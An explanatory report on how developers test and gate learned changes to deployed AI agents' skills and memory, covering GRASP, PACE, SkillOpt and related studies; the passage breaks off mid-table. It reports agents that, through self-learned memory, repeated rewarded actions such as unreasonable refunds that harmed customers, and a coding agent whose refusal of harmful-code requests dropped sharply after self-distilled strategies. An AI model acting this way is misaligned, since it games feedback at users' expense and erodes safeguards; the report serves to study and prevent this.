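# Evidence required before a deployed AI agent adopts a learned change in behaviour

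## Learned changes in deployed agents and how they are gated

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search function or a company's order system and reading the results. Software called the harness gives the model prompts, tools, memory and checks. The agent state is everything that persists between tasks and shapes how the agent acts: the model's weights, the prompt, the memory, the tools, the settings and any stored procedures, called skills. In older systems, engineers set all of this before release. Agents now increasingly edit parts of it after release, based on their own experience, and an edit that stays can affect every later task. Some edits help, some do nothing and some do harm, so a developer needs evidence before keeping one.

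*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), sorts these changes by which part of the agent they alter. Updates to the weights are slower but more stable over the long term, while updates to prompts, memory, tools and control logic are usually faster and easier to reverse. Products on the market already make the faster kind of change. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes an "auto memory" of notes that the model writes from a user's corrections and preferences. The software loads these notes at the start of every conversation as non-binding guidance for the model.

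A hypothetical shop runs a customer-support agent under a policy that allows thirty days for ordinary returns and ninety for goods that arrived damaged. On day 41, a customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent applies the thirty-day limit and refuses a refund, but a human supervisor overturns the decision. The agent then writes itself a rule to approve the refund whenever a customer reports that an item arrived damaged. That rule would have produced the correct decision about the kettle, but it omits the ninety-day limit.

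In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a service agent with a growing memory through 100 rounds of simulated customers and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady until a sudden collapse at round 60. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and come to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten queries are few, but the team also wrote 40 cases by hand, across sales, service, medicine and finance, and planted past successes in the agent's memory. Leading models then often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when this harmed the customer or the business. Without the memory, none of them did so in any of the 40 cases.

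### Procedures and traits

The kettle rule is a procedure with a trigger (a report of damage), an action (approve the refund) and a result that anyone can check against the order record. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent skills, similarly defines a skill as having four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which the agent or another program can call it. The agent needs the first part to decide whether to use the skill, and whatever called the skill needs the third to determine when to resume.

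A trait, such as caution or flattery, has no specific trigger, so an agent that has grown more generous will be generous about late returns, discount requests and lost parcels, and each decision may look defensible by itself. Traits can also change when nobody proposed changing them. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software-repair tasks, then gave it requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it learned the strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. Telling it to treat these memories as reference material raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

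A developer can therefore test the kettle rule for harm using only damage reports and similar claims. Detecting a loss of caution requires a sample drawn from many kinds of work, including work unrelated to the lessons.

### The learning loop

A full learning loop has eight steps: run, record, diagnose, propose, test, promote, monitor and roll back. The agent runs on live tasks while the harness records messages, tool calls and outcomes. An engineer, or more often a language model, diagnoses a failure (for example, the agent applied the wrong time limit to a refund) and proposes a change (the refund rule). The developer tests the changed agent against the version now in service. A gate, the rule for judging that evidence, determines whether the change is promoted into the agent's lasting state. The operator then monitors refunds and rolls the agent back to its earlier version if they go wrong.

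Few systems handle every step equally thoroughly. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on changing skill libraries, 103 of them from 2026, and finds that the systems differ mainly in which stages they implement, which signal drives the edits, and where they place the verifier. A verifier is a check that scores a finished task, such as a program that compares the refund paid with the refund owed. Some systems also involve a person. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MOSS, built for production-grade agents. MOSS tests each change against failures from real use, requires the user's approval before deployment, and restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks.

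### Two common defaults

Early language-model agents stored lessons without testing them first. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which goes straight into memory for the next try. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. Bad lessons did little harm because the agent retried the same task, so a useless reflection soon showed up as another failure, and the memory usually held only one to three reflections. A support agent that stores rules permanently and faces a different problem with the next customer has neither protection. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that still uses this kind of untested memory, capped at three entries.

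*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried lessons from one task to others. Its model compared failed and successful attempts and maintained a shared list of rules by adding, editing, upvoting and downvoting them. A new rule starts with a count of two, gains one for each upvote or edit, loses one for each downvote, and is removed when the count reaches zero. The model votes based on its own reading of past attempts, and no step compares the agent's results with and without the rule. Such a comparison would be useful because the rules an agent writes for itself may not help. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3.

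Under the other default, the developer does test the change, scoring the incumbent and the candidate on the same validation tasks and keeping the candidate if its average is higher. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual rule in systems that edit a skill document. The paper also counts the regressions this rule lets through, meaning tasks that the incumbent had solved and the edited agent got wrong. Across five benchmarks and four models, regressions ranged from 2.5% of previously solved tasks on ALFWorld to 42.8% on OfficeQA.

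Suppose the support agent handles 70 of 100 recorded cases correctly. The kettle rule fixes nine damage claims but breaks eight others by paying out after the ninety days have passed. The score rises to 71, so the system adopts the rule, along with eight new errors. Scores can also rise by chance, because validation sets are small and an agent's results vary between runs. A system that tries many edits and keeps every one that raises the score will keep some that raised it only by chance. *PACE* (2026) addresses this problem with the statistics of repeated testing.

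### Four kinds of evidence

Judging whether a learned change improved results requires measured outcomes, and the judgment is only as reliable as the verifier that scores them. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, the measure was a customer's rating, and the bad refund earned a high one. A program that checks each payment against the shop's policy would have scored the refund as a failure.

Wang and colleagues compare the two versions of the agent case by case and count only the cases where their results differ. Five cases fixed and three broken is weak evidence that the change helps, because a fair coin gives five or more heads in eight tosses more than a third of the time. Eight fixed and none broken would happen by chance only once in 256 times. A rule that keeps any change that raises the score would accept both results.

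A causal hypothesis explains why a change should help by stating what caused the failure, in a form that a test could refute. For example, the agent may have refused the request about the damaged kettle because it never looked up the policy on damaged goods. If so, making it look up that policy should fix the case without blanket approval of such requests. If the real fault was a wrong delivery date in the order system, the new rule would fix the kettle case by accident and leave the fault in place for every other customer.

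What happens on earlier work? Replay uses recorded past tasks to test the changed agent, and methods vary in how much of the old situation they run again. Cai and colleagues show why past successes belong in the test along with past failures. Score each task from 0 to 1 and let Z be the share of work on which the incumbent fails. The overall effect of a change is then

Z × (average gain on failed work) + (1 − Z) × (average change on successful work).

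If the support agent fails on 10% of cases and a rule fixes half of those, it gains 5 points overall. An average loss of about 5.6 points on the other 90% cancels that gain. Testing a rule only on the agent's failures is most misleading when the agent is already good, because there are few failures to fix and many successes the rule could break. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a gate that checks for losses as well as gains. A candidate must gain at least a set margin on the current batch of tasks and must not lose more than a set tolerance on any recent batch.

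### From proof to test scores

The strictest gate on record is theoretical. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains a proof searcher and axioms about its hardware, its environment, its own code and a utility function for future reward. The program rewrites itself only after the searcher finds a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching further, so the proof must also account for better rewrites that the program might find later. Schmidhuber therefore called each accepted change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

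Schmidhuber notes that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, even a real one. This standard rules out nearly every improvement to practical AI systems. For example, whether a coding agent benefits from an extra tool depends on how its model was trained and what it is working on, and nobody has axioms describing those factors.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead of proof to evaluate changes. The system starts with one coding agent, has it rewrite its own code, and scores each new version on programming benchmarks. Each version first gets 10 tasks. Those that pass get 50 more, and the strongest are tested on 200 in total. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

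The archive kept every version that compiled and could still edit code, whatever its test score. A higher score only made a version more likely to become a parent. The line leading to the best agent passed through two versions that scored below their own parents, and a rule that kept only versions that outscored their parents would have discarded both. The researchers could keep weaker versions because the agents ran in sandboxes and none went into real use. A shop cannot put a worse support agent in front of customers in the hope that its descendants will be better. Zhang and colleagues call benchmark gains a "necessary but insufficient" sign of progress.

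### The two costs of a gate

Any gate can accept a change that brings no real improvement (a false promotion) or reject one that would have helped (a missed improvement). Stricter rules generally reduce false promotions but increase missed improvements, unless the developer does more testing.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, measured this trade-off on a small problem where they knew the true value of every option. The problem was to choose how finely a numerical-integration routine should divide its interval. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each under several gates. The quick screen compared the two versions on eight sampled tasks, and the full gate added a proper statistical test for proposals that passed the screen.

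| Gate | Runs with a false promotion | Final success rate | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| Quick screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen plus statistical test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Rejecting every learned change prevents false promotions but leaves the system about thirty points worse off. The full gate scored about two points higher than the quick screen but required nearly nine times as much testing. When Wu and colleagues required more accuracy from the routine, the quick screen made no errors and scored the same as the full gate.

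Their simulations with noisier evidence show the other drawback more clearly. At the conventional 5% error level, the test passed a candidate with a modest real gain 28.7% of the time. Under a schedule that tightens with each attempt to cap the risk over a whole run, the pass rate at the tenth attempt was 4.6%, so most such improvements would never be adopted. Strictness is not always this harmful. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the gate that required reliable wins finished with the highest score in all 20 settings, probably because each bad edit that the looser gate accepted became the base for the next edit.

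Rolling back a wrongly promoted rule limits the harm but does not undo all of it. The shop can delete the kettle rule in a moment, but it cannot easily recover the refunds it has already paid. The agent may also have written other rules from cases it handled under the kettle rule, and deleting that rule does not remove them.

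## GRASP: testing new skills on past failures and successes

An organisation that tests a new rule before adopting it may never need to roll it back, provided the test includes work the agent already does well. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) built such a test for agents that work with electronic health records, then removed its parts one at a time to find out which mattered.

The agents read and write records through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, and their mistakes are mostly procedural. For example, a request may identify a patient by hospital number while the server files test results under an internal identifier. An agent that searches by hospital number fails, regardless of its medical knowledge. One skill GRASP produced tells the agent to look the patient up first, wait for the reply, and use the internal identifier from that reply in every later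 search or order.

Each skill is a short text file with a trigger, a rule, an example of the wrong and the right way to act, and sometimes a check to make after an action. The library starts empty and holds at most ten skills. The harness puts all of them in the agent's prompt, and the model's weights never change.

### From failures to proposed edits

GRASP trains on 96 tasks, which the agent works through five times in batches of 48. After each batch, a language model compares every failed attempt with the expected answer and labels the failure by its mechanism. The label must point to a correction, so "date filter omitted" is usable and "wrong answer" is not. Failures with the same label form a group, which can be as small as one failure. The model reuses an old label when one fits, so the list grows slowly, from about 12 labels after the first batch to about 22 after the tenth.

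A skill writer, which is the same model as the agent, then proposes up to four edits, starting with the largest group. For each edit, it reads that group's failed attempts, a sample of successes, a summary of the current skills with their track record, and the labels of the other groups. It can add, modify or remove a skill. When the library is full, it can add a skill only by removing another.

Modification suits a case like the kettle rule, which is best corrected by inserting the missing ninety-day limit. A system that can only add new rules would have to store a second rule beside the faulty one, and the agent might follow the wrong one.

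The labels are diagnoses, and GRASP never tests them directly, so a skill written for the wrong reason passes if the results improve.

### The probe and the acceptance rule

The gate tests each candidate on a probe of 36 tasks. Up to 18 are tasks the agent failed earlier, and up to 18 are tasks it got right, spread across the types of work. None comes from the batch that prompted the edit, so a candidate cannot pass just by fixing the cases its writer has just read. But the agent goes through the same 96 tasks five times, so some of its existing skills may have come from the probe tasks. Moll and colleagues therefore took their final scores from a separate set of tasks.

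Before testing any candidate, the system runs the incumbent on the same 36 tasks, because the recorded results come from earlier versions of the library. A skill adopted one batch ago may already solve three of the old failures, and without a new baseline, a useless candidate would get credit for all three. The current library may also fail two tasks that an older version got right, and those failures would otherwise count against a candidate that didn't cause them.

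Let F₀ be the number of old failures that the incumbent now solves, and R₀ the number of old successes that it now gets wrong. F and R are the same counts for the candidate. The candidate passes only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

The first condition requires the candidate to fix more tasks than it breaks, compared with the incumbent. The second, a regression budget, bars it from failing more of the previously successful tasks than the incumbent does, whatever it gains elsewhere. The system adopts the passing candidate with the largest net gain, or leaves the library unchanged if none passes.

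Here is an example with two invented candidates:

| Version | Old failures solved (F) | Old successes failed (R) | Net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 3 | 2 | n/a | n/a |
| Candidate A | 8 | 2 | 5 − 0 = 5 | Passes |
| Candidate B | 11 | 3 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Fails |

Rejecting B can be right even though it solves 26 of the 36 tasks in a full probe and A solves only 24, because half of the probe consists of old failures. If the shop's support agent fails on only 10% of its ordinary work, B's eight extra fixes out of 18 would add about 4.4 percentage points to its success rate, but its one extra regression out of 18 would subtract 5, leaving the agent slightly worse off. A would add about 2.8 points and lose nothing. For an agent that fails on 60% of its work, B would be the better choice, with a gain of about 24 points against 17 for A. The budget therefore makes most sense for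 an agent that already performs well, although one extra failure among 18 tasks is weak evidence of a real loss.

The budget also has a gap because it compares totals, not individual tasks. A candidate could fix both of the incumbent's lapses, break two other tasks and still have R = 2. If the winning candidate fails any task that previously succeeded, the system makes one attempt to reduce the damage. The skill writer receives the failed attempts and tries to narrow the skill's trigger or add an exception. The narrower version replaces the original only if it scores higher and stays within the budget.

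Over five training runs, 16% of candidates passed, and 36% of batches ended with no edit. The median accepted edit had a net gain of three tasks. A gain that small can arise by chance, which is the problem *PACE* addresses. Moll and colleagues argue that a probe of 36 tasks was enough, because final accuracy was 88.8% with 36 tasks, 86.5% with 72 and 82.3% with 16. But they ran each size only three times, and the results at 72 tasks varied by more than ten points between runs.

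### Results on health-record tasks

The main test was MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks of ten types that agents carry out on a working FHIR server. Moll and colleagues kept two of the types out of training to see whether the skills would help with unfamiliar work. On new tasks of the eight familiar types, GRASP raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that runs on a single GPU, from 40.6% to 88.8%. The best of five rival methods reached 67.8%. On the two unfamiliar types, GRASP raised accuracy from 8.7% to 56.3%.

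Four other models gained between 17.2 and 40.3 points on the familiar types. Results were weaker on the second version of the benchmark, which has longer tasks with several decisions. On that version, gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.1% to 76.9%, but GPT-4.1 stayed at about 70%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 failed most often by using up their eight permitted actions while paging through search results, and no method corrected this.

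A verifier checked every answer and every proposed order for an exact match with the expected one. This is strong evidence about whether the agents operated the software correctly, but it doesn't show whether they gave good care. One learned skill lists drug codes that are specific to the benchmark's data and differ from the standard codes used in practice. GRASP kept the skill because it helped on the test, but it would be wrong in a hospital. Moll and colleagues say that clinical use would require clinician review of each skill and a comparison against current practice.

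A skill could also pass an exact-match test by storing answers instead of a procedure, because the skill writer sees the expected answers to the training tasks. Moll and colleagues searched all 106 learned libraries for stored answers. They found 30 values from the training tasks, all inside worked examples, and nothing from the held-out tasks apart from a few medical constants. The large gains on unfamiliar task types are further evidence against memorisation, since stored answers would not help there.

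### Which parts of the gate mattered

To find the source of the gain, Moll and colleagues retrained gpt-oss-120b on MedAgentBench with parts of the system removed. They ran each reduced version three times.

| Version | Accuracy on familiar task types |
|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 88.8% |
| No grouping of failures | 84.4% |
| No regression budget | 81.8% |
| Probe contains only old failures | 80.2% |
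| Writer can add skills but not modify or remove them | 80.2% |
| Full probe run, but the writer picks the edit | 70.8% |
| Full probe run, but the edit is picked at random | 67.2% |
| No gate, up to four edits per batch | 63.5% |
| No gate, one edit per batch | 40.1% |
| No skills | 40.6% |

The two versions that ran every candidate on the full probe but chose an edit without using the scores are matched-compute controls. They are needed because GRASP makes hundreds more model calls per batch than a system without a gate, and extra computation often improves results by itself. Their accuracy stayed near that of the ungated version with four edits, about 18 to 22 points below full GRASP. This rules out the extra computation as the explanation for full GRASP's higher accuracy and leaves the use of the scores.

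The controls also provide evidence on whether a model can judge its own lessons, as ExpeL's model did by voting. Accuracy was 70.8% with the edit the skill writer preferred and 67.2% with one chosen at random, a gap well within the variation between runs. The skill writer had read the failures and written all four edits, but its choice among them was not measurably better than chance.

Moll and colleagues conclude that writing skills without validation is no better than having no skills, but their table supports this only for one edit per batch. With four ungated edits per batch, the agent scored about 23 points higher than the version with no skills. Every version also had a second safeguard. The researchers scored the library on 80 validation tasks after each pass through the training tasks, and at the end they restored the library with the best score. A deployed agent that adopts every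 edit and never reverts to an earlier library would lack this safeguard too.

Removing the regression budget lowered the score by seven points. The weaker gate still required a net gain, so the drop measures the benefit of rejecting trades like candidate B. The full version's results varied by nearly six points between runs, so the budget probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

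### Where the gate did not help

Held-out testing does not fully explain GRASP's gains. Moll and colleagues added the same gate to the five rival methods, again with gpt-oss-120b on MedAgentBench. When each method proposed one candidate at a time, all five improved on familiar task types, by 1.6 to 15 points, but none improved on unfamiliar ones. GRASP, also proposing one candidate at a time, gained 33.3 points on familiar types and 23.7 on unfamiliar ones from the same gate. With four candidates each, no rival scored above 62.2% on familiar types or 26.1% on unfamiliar ones.

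The paper's explanation is that GRASP applies the gate to a small library that it can revise, while the rivals mostly accumulate notes. This fits the memory methods better than it fits ExpeL, whose list is also short (at most 20 rules) and open to revision. ExpeL with the gate and four candidates still reached only 55.9% and 13.3%, perhaps partly because its four proposals often produced the same list, which left the gate little to choose from. GRASP scored 80.2% when it could only add skills, far above every gated rival, so the ability to revise accounts for only part of the gap. The form and content of the skills probably matter too, because the gate can select only among the edits it receives.

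The gate also protects only the kinds of work in its probe. On the two unfamiliar task types in the second version of MedAgentBench, three of the five models did worse with GRASP's skills than with none. Two of these losses were small enough to be noise. The third model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 83.6% to 67.0% on average, with wide variation between runs. All its accepted skills had passed the regression budget, but the old successes in the probe came from other types of task. So a probe catches an over-broad rule only if it contains a case where the rule misfires, and tests written to expose such misfires would be more dependable.

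Outside medicine, the benefit of GRASP depended on whether tasks repeat and have a checkable result. It raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 23.3% to 51.7% on the household tasks of ALFWorld and from 20.7% to 41.3% on a simulated shopping site. It added five points on database queries and 0.9 points on open-ended work in an operating system, but the 0.9-point gain was no larger than the noise. Each test set had only 20 to 60 tasks.

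A skill library that helps an agent with one set of tools can harm it with another. Skills learned on MedAgentBench lowered accuracy on another health-record benchmark from 51.5% to 47.2% because they led the agent to write tool calls in a format the other system did not accept. Changing the model has less predictable effects. gpt-oss-120b did worse on familiar tasks with a library written by GPT-5.4 than with its own (76.0% against 88.8%), but better on unfamiliar ones (77.8% against 56.3%). A developer who replaces the model or the tools should therefore run the gate again on the skills already in use.

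Validation accounts for most of the model calls made in training. Each batch required 534 calls, about 3.7 times as many as the simplest memory method, and 411 of them were for the probe. The finished library adds about 5,600 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt, while most of the rival methods added between 34,000 and 53,000.

MedAgentBench also makes tests easy to repeat. It checks a proposed order without carrying it out, so the agent can attempt the same task again from the same records. A shop cannot refund the same customer repeatedly to compare versions of its agent, so it would need a simulated order system to run such a probe.

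### Rewriting skills with no outcome evidence

GRASP's ungated versions at least learned from observed failures. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, removed outcome evidence altogether. They gave a model an expert's skill and a one-sentence topic, and asked it to find problems and improve the text. The model saw no tasks, results or judgement of its work. It revised its own output in this way for thirty rounds, and an agent built on the same model used the resulting skill. Some products work in a similar way. According to Guo and colleagues, Nous Research's Hermes Agent by default edits skills without a test.

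The team tested six models on SkillsBench, a collection of 87 tasks in fields from natural science to office work, each with an automatic verifier. The average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. After thirty rewrites, every model scored between 10.3 and 23 points lower than with the original skills. On a set of logic questions, thirty rewrites lowered average accuracy from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same level as with no skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models scored without a skill.

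To find out what the rewriting removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills of its own from the topic alone. They divided each expert skill into items, such as steps, commands and paragraphs, and used a language model to check which items appeared in the ten. Of the items that appeared in all ten, which the model would have written anyway, 84.2% survived thirty rounds, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none, which were the expert's distinctive contribution.

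The researchers then restored lost items to test whether losing them had caused the decline. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate was 40.2% with the original skills and 25.7% after thirty rewrites. Restoring the lost items that no self-written skill contained raised it to 34.5%, while restoring the other lost items raised it only to 30.1%. Restoring all the lost items raised it to 35.8%, little more than restoring the first group alone. This experiment is better evidence about the cause than the survival figures, which show only that the skills lost content while the scores fell.

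Guo and colleagues began with expert documents, which contained knowledge that a bad edit could remove, while GRASP began with an empty library, so the two studies do not measure the same thing. But both show that a model's confidence in its own edit is poor evidence that the edit helps. Guo and colleagues also warn that success on the tasks tested does not guarantee that a rewrite has kept knowledge needed elsewhere. For example, a support agent might tidy its refund policy and drop an exception for goods sent to one island. A probe would reveal the loss only if it included an order from that island.

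They also developed SkillDiff, which leaves the expert's text unchanged but marks the items that the model would not have written and adds a note to follow them exactly. All six agents improved on SkillsBench, by 4.8 points on average. For an expert-written skill, keeping the text and highlighting its unusual parts was safer than an untested rewrite.

### Microsoft's SkillOpt and Foundry

Microsoft has applied outcome tests to skills in a research system and in a commercial platform. Microsoft Research's *SkillOpt* trains a skill file while the model stays fixed. A separate model reads successful and failed attempts and proposes small additions, deletions and replacements, up to a limit per step. The system adopts an edited skill only if it scores strictly higher than the current one on held-out validation tasks. It also keeps a record of rejected edits and shows it to the proposing model,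 so that the model can avoid repeating them. Removing this record lowered scores on all three benchmarks where the researchers tested its removal.

With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.8 to 82.3. Across 52 combinations of benchmark, model and software, it matched or beat every method in the comparison, including skills written by people. In six case studies, the finished skills contained only one to four accepted edits. On OfficeQA, a single edit raised the score by 39 points.

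SkillOpt's rule has no regression budget, so it would select candidate B over candidate A. Wang and colleagues counted regressions under this kind of gate. The headline results from Microsoft Research are averages, which do not show how many earlier successes the edits broke.

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, applies a related process to live services. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) describes the platform's Skill Optimization feature using a real case. A customer asked a retail agent to cancel a $33 order placed four hours earlier. The agent promised a full refund, although the policy in its prompt set a $5 fee for cancellations after two hours. The software logged no error, so the mistake was visible only in the trace, the stored record of the agent's messages and actions. Other traces from the same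 week contained the same mistake.

Skill Optimization takes a sample of recent traces, with any feedback on them, and labels each one acceptable or in need of improvement. A model then compares each trace with others that had the opposite outcome and writes lessons. Every lesson must quote its trace. The system deletes quotations that it cannot find in the trace and discards any lesson left without one. This guards against invented evidence, but a lesson can still be wrong, because the model can quote a real sentence and misread what caused the outcome. A planning step then combines the lessons into the smallest change that should fix the pattern, either a new skill or an update to an existing one.

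If the team has set up an evaluation, the system scores the candidate against the current agent on traces that it did not learn from. Every candidate also goes through quality checks and a security scan. The scan is needed because, as Li notes, skill files can carry malicious instructions that an agent is inclined to trust. But neither the scan nor a check on text quality can show that a skill improves results, so a team without an evaluation has much weaker evidence.

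Accepted candidates become fixed, numbered versions, and none goes live automatically. The developer sees what kept going wrong, the reason for each edit and the traces behind it, then decides whether to attach the skill to the agent, and can later return to the previous version. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), Foundry's agent optimizer, which proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model, was still in preview at the time.

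Komma and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2 points, and a maximum of 19.9, on questions the agents had not seen. These figures come from Microsoft's internal benchmarks, which are modelled on common business tasks, not from customers' live agents. For teams with no evaluator, the system writes its own scoring rubric, which correctly indicated whether a skill helped or hurt in 31 of 35 runs. In the other four, a team that relied on the rubric alone could have adopted a skill that made its agent worse or rejected one that helped.

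## PACE: telling a real improvement from chance

A useless edit can raise an agent's score by luck, even when the verifier never makes a mistake. *PACE* ("paired anytime-valid commit evaluation"), a June 2026 paper, treats each decision to promote an edit as a statistical test and limits how often a useless edit can pass.

### Repeated testing on one test set

Suppose someone rewords the support agent's greeting, which has no effect on refunds. The shop runs the old and new versions on 40 test cases, and by chance their results differ on ten. The new version scores higher if it wins at least six of those ten, which has a 38% probability when each version is equally likely to win each case. The greedy rule promotes any edit that raises the score, so fifty such edits would produce about 19 false promotions if the system reran both versions each time. A larger test set makes the lucky gains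 smaller, but a useless edit still has almost an even chance of scoring higher than the old one.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a real edit that required a coding agent to check that its program would pass the first example in a problem before finishing. On 40 test problems, scores rose on four, fell on two and stayed the same on 34, so the greedy rule promoted the edit. On 300 other problems, the average share of checks that the agent's programs passed fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. In one of those problems, the first example involved only whole weeks, and the agent's new program ignored the leftover days that mattered in later examples.

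Reusing the test set causes a further problem. A held-out test gives an unbiased estimate because the candidate doesn't depend on it, but this stops being true once earlier test results influence later candidates. The study of this problem, called adaptive data analysis, began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an analyst who wants to predict a label from a large number of variables. The analyst keeps the variables that correlate with the label in the same direction in both the training data and the held-out data, combines them into a classifier, and tests it on the same held-out data. If no variable is really related to the label, the analyst has kept the ones that matched the held-out data by chance, so the classifier's score on that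 data is too high. An agent has the same problem when it keeps the edits that did well on its 40 test cases and builds the next edit on top of them.

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Thresholdout, which limits what an analyst can learn from the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a score, the algorithm compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. Taken literally, the published bound requires more than 600,000 held-out cases to keep a single answer within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The bound is probably much stricter than practice requires, but agents often have only a few dozen test tasks.

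### How the test works

PACE compares the two versions of the agent one task at a time:

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same task.
2. If both succeed or both fail, discard the result as a tie.
3. Otherwise, update a running total called wealth, which starts at 1. Multiply it by 1.5 if only the candidate succeeded (a win) and by 0.5 if only the incumbent did (a loss).
4. Promote the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

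Using the same tasks for both versions prevents either from looking better because it received easier ones. The multipliers correspond to a gambler who stakes half her money, at even odds, on the candidate winning each untied task. Let p be the candidate's chance of winning such a task. On average, each bet multiplies her wealth by

1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, p is at most one half, so her wealth does not grow on average. Statisticians call a running total with this property an e-process. Ville's inequality limits how high it can climb by luck:

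P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

PACE sets α at 0.05, so the threshold is 20. In betting terms, a gambler who starts with 1, cannot go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If her chance were higher, she could stop there and finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in such games.

The word "ever" means that the harness can check the result after every task and stop at any point. An ordinary paired test, such as the one Wang and colleagues use in *SAGE*, assumes a single check after a fixed number of tasks. At the 5% level, a candidate with five wins and no losses passes. A developer who checked after every untied task and stopped at the first pass would promote about 10% of useless candidates within 18 untied tasks.

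PACE permits constant checking but demands more wins:

| Losses so far | Wins needed under PACE | Wins needed in a single fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 |

Seven straight wins bring wealth to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6. With one loss, nine wins give only 19.2, so the candidate needs a tenth. The coding edit that the greedy rule promoted, with four wins and two losses, would have ended with wealth of about 1.3.

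### Why small gains usually fail

Because each result multiplies wealth, its typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the multipliers:

p × ln 1.5 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5.

Typical wealth neither grows nor shrinks when p, the candidate's chance of winning an untied task, is about 0.63. A candidate with a lower p tends to lose wealth, even if it is better than the incumbent. At p = 0.6, rare winning streaks make average wealth grow by 10% per untied task, but typical wealth shrinks by about 3%. Even with unlimited test tasks, a candidate with p = 0.6 has less than an even chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20.

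A better version is much less likely to pass when the test set is small. Suppose the support agent's two versions differ on ten of 40 cases, and the new one has a 60% chance of winning each of those ten, a real gain of five percentage points. It can pass only by winning the first eight, which happens 1.7% of the time. A version with a 90% chance of winning each, a gain of 20 points, passes 43% of the time.

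A smaller stake helps detect small gains but takes longer. With a stake of a fifth of the wealth, the wealth grows at p = 0.6 but typically takes about 150 untied tasks to reach 20. A gate can also run several bets with different stakes and use their average wealth. This average also starts at 1, and its expected value cannot grow if the candidate is useless, so Ville's inequality still applies. Gao and colleagues average the wealth from four stakes ranging from 0.1 to 0.75, as do Wu and colleagues in their numerical-integration experiment.

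### A guarantee for each candidate

PACE resets wealth to 1 for each new candidate and keeps no count of how many it has tested. The 5% limit therefore applies to each candidate separately, and 100 useless candidates may yield up to five false promotions on average.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* caps the risk for a whole run with a tightening schedule that allows the k-th candidate an error chance of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The sum of these chances never exceeds 0.05, however many candidates are tested. Under that schedule, PACE's first candidate would need ten straight wins, the tenth 19 and the hundredth 31. A set of 40 test cases could rarely supply that many wins when most results are ties.

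The 5% limit also holds only if the test tasks are a fair sample for the candidate being tested. If earlier results on the same tasks shaped the candidate, it may win more often on them than it would on new work, and Ville's inequality then no longer guarantees the limit. *PACE* acknowledges this and relies on experiments to show that the test still works in practice.

### Experiments with small models

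The agents in those experiments were versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They solved grade-school maths problems, and only their prompts changed. In each round, another language model proposed one edit, and the gate tested it on the same 40 problems. A separate audit on 120 problems then checked each promoted edit, and the promotion counted as false if the audit score did not rise.

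For one experiment, the researcher planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would be a large, known improvement. The 0.5-billion-parameter model could not do the maths even without this instruction, so the experiment used only the two larger models, with five runs each.

| Model and gate | Promotions per run | False promotions | Average gain in accuracy |
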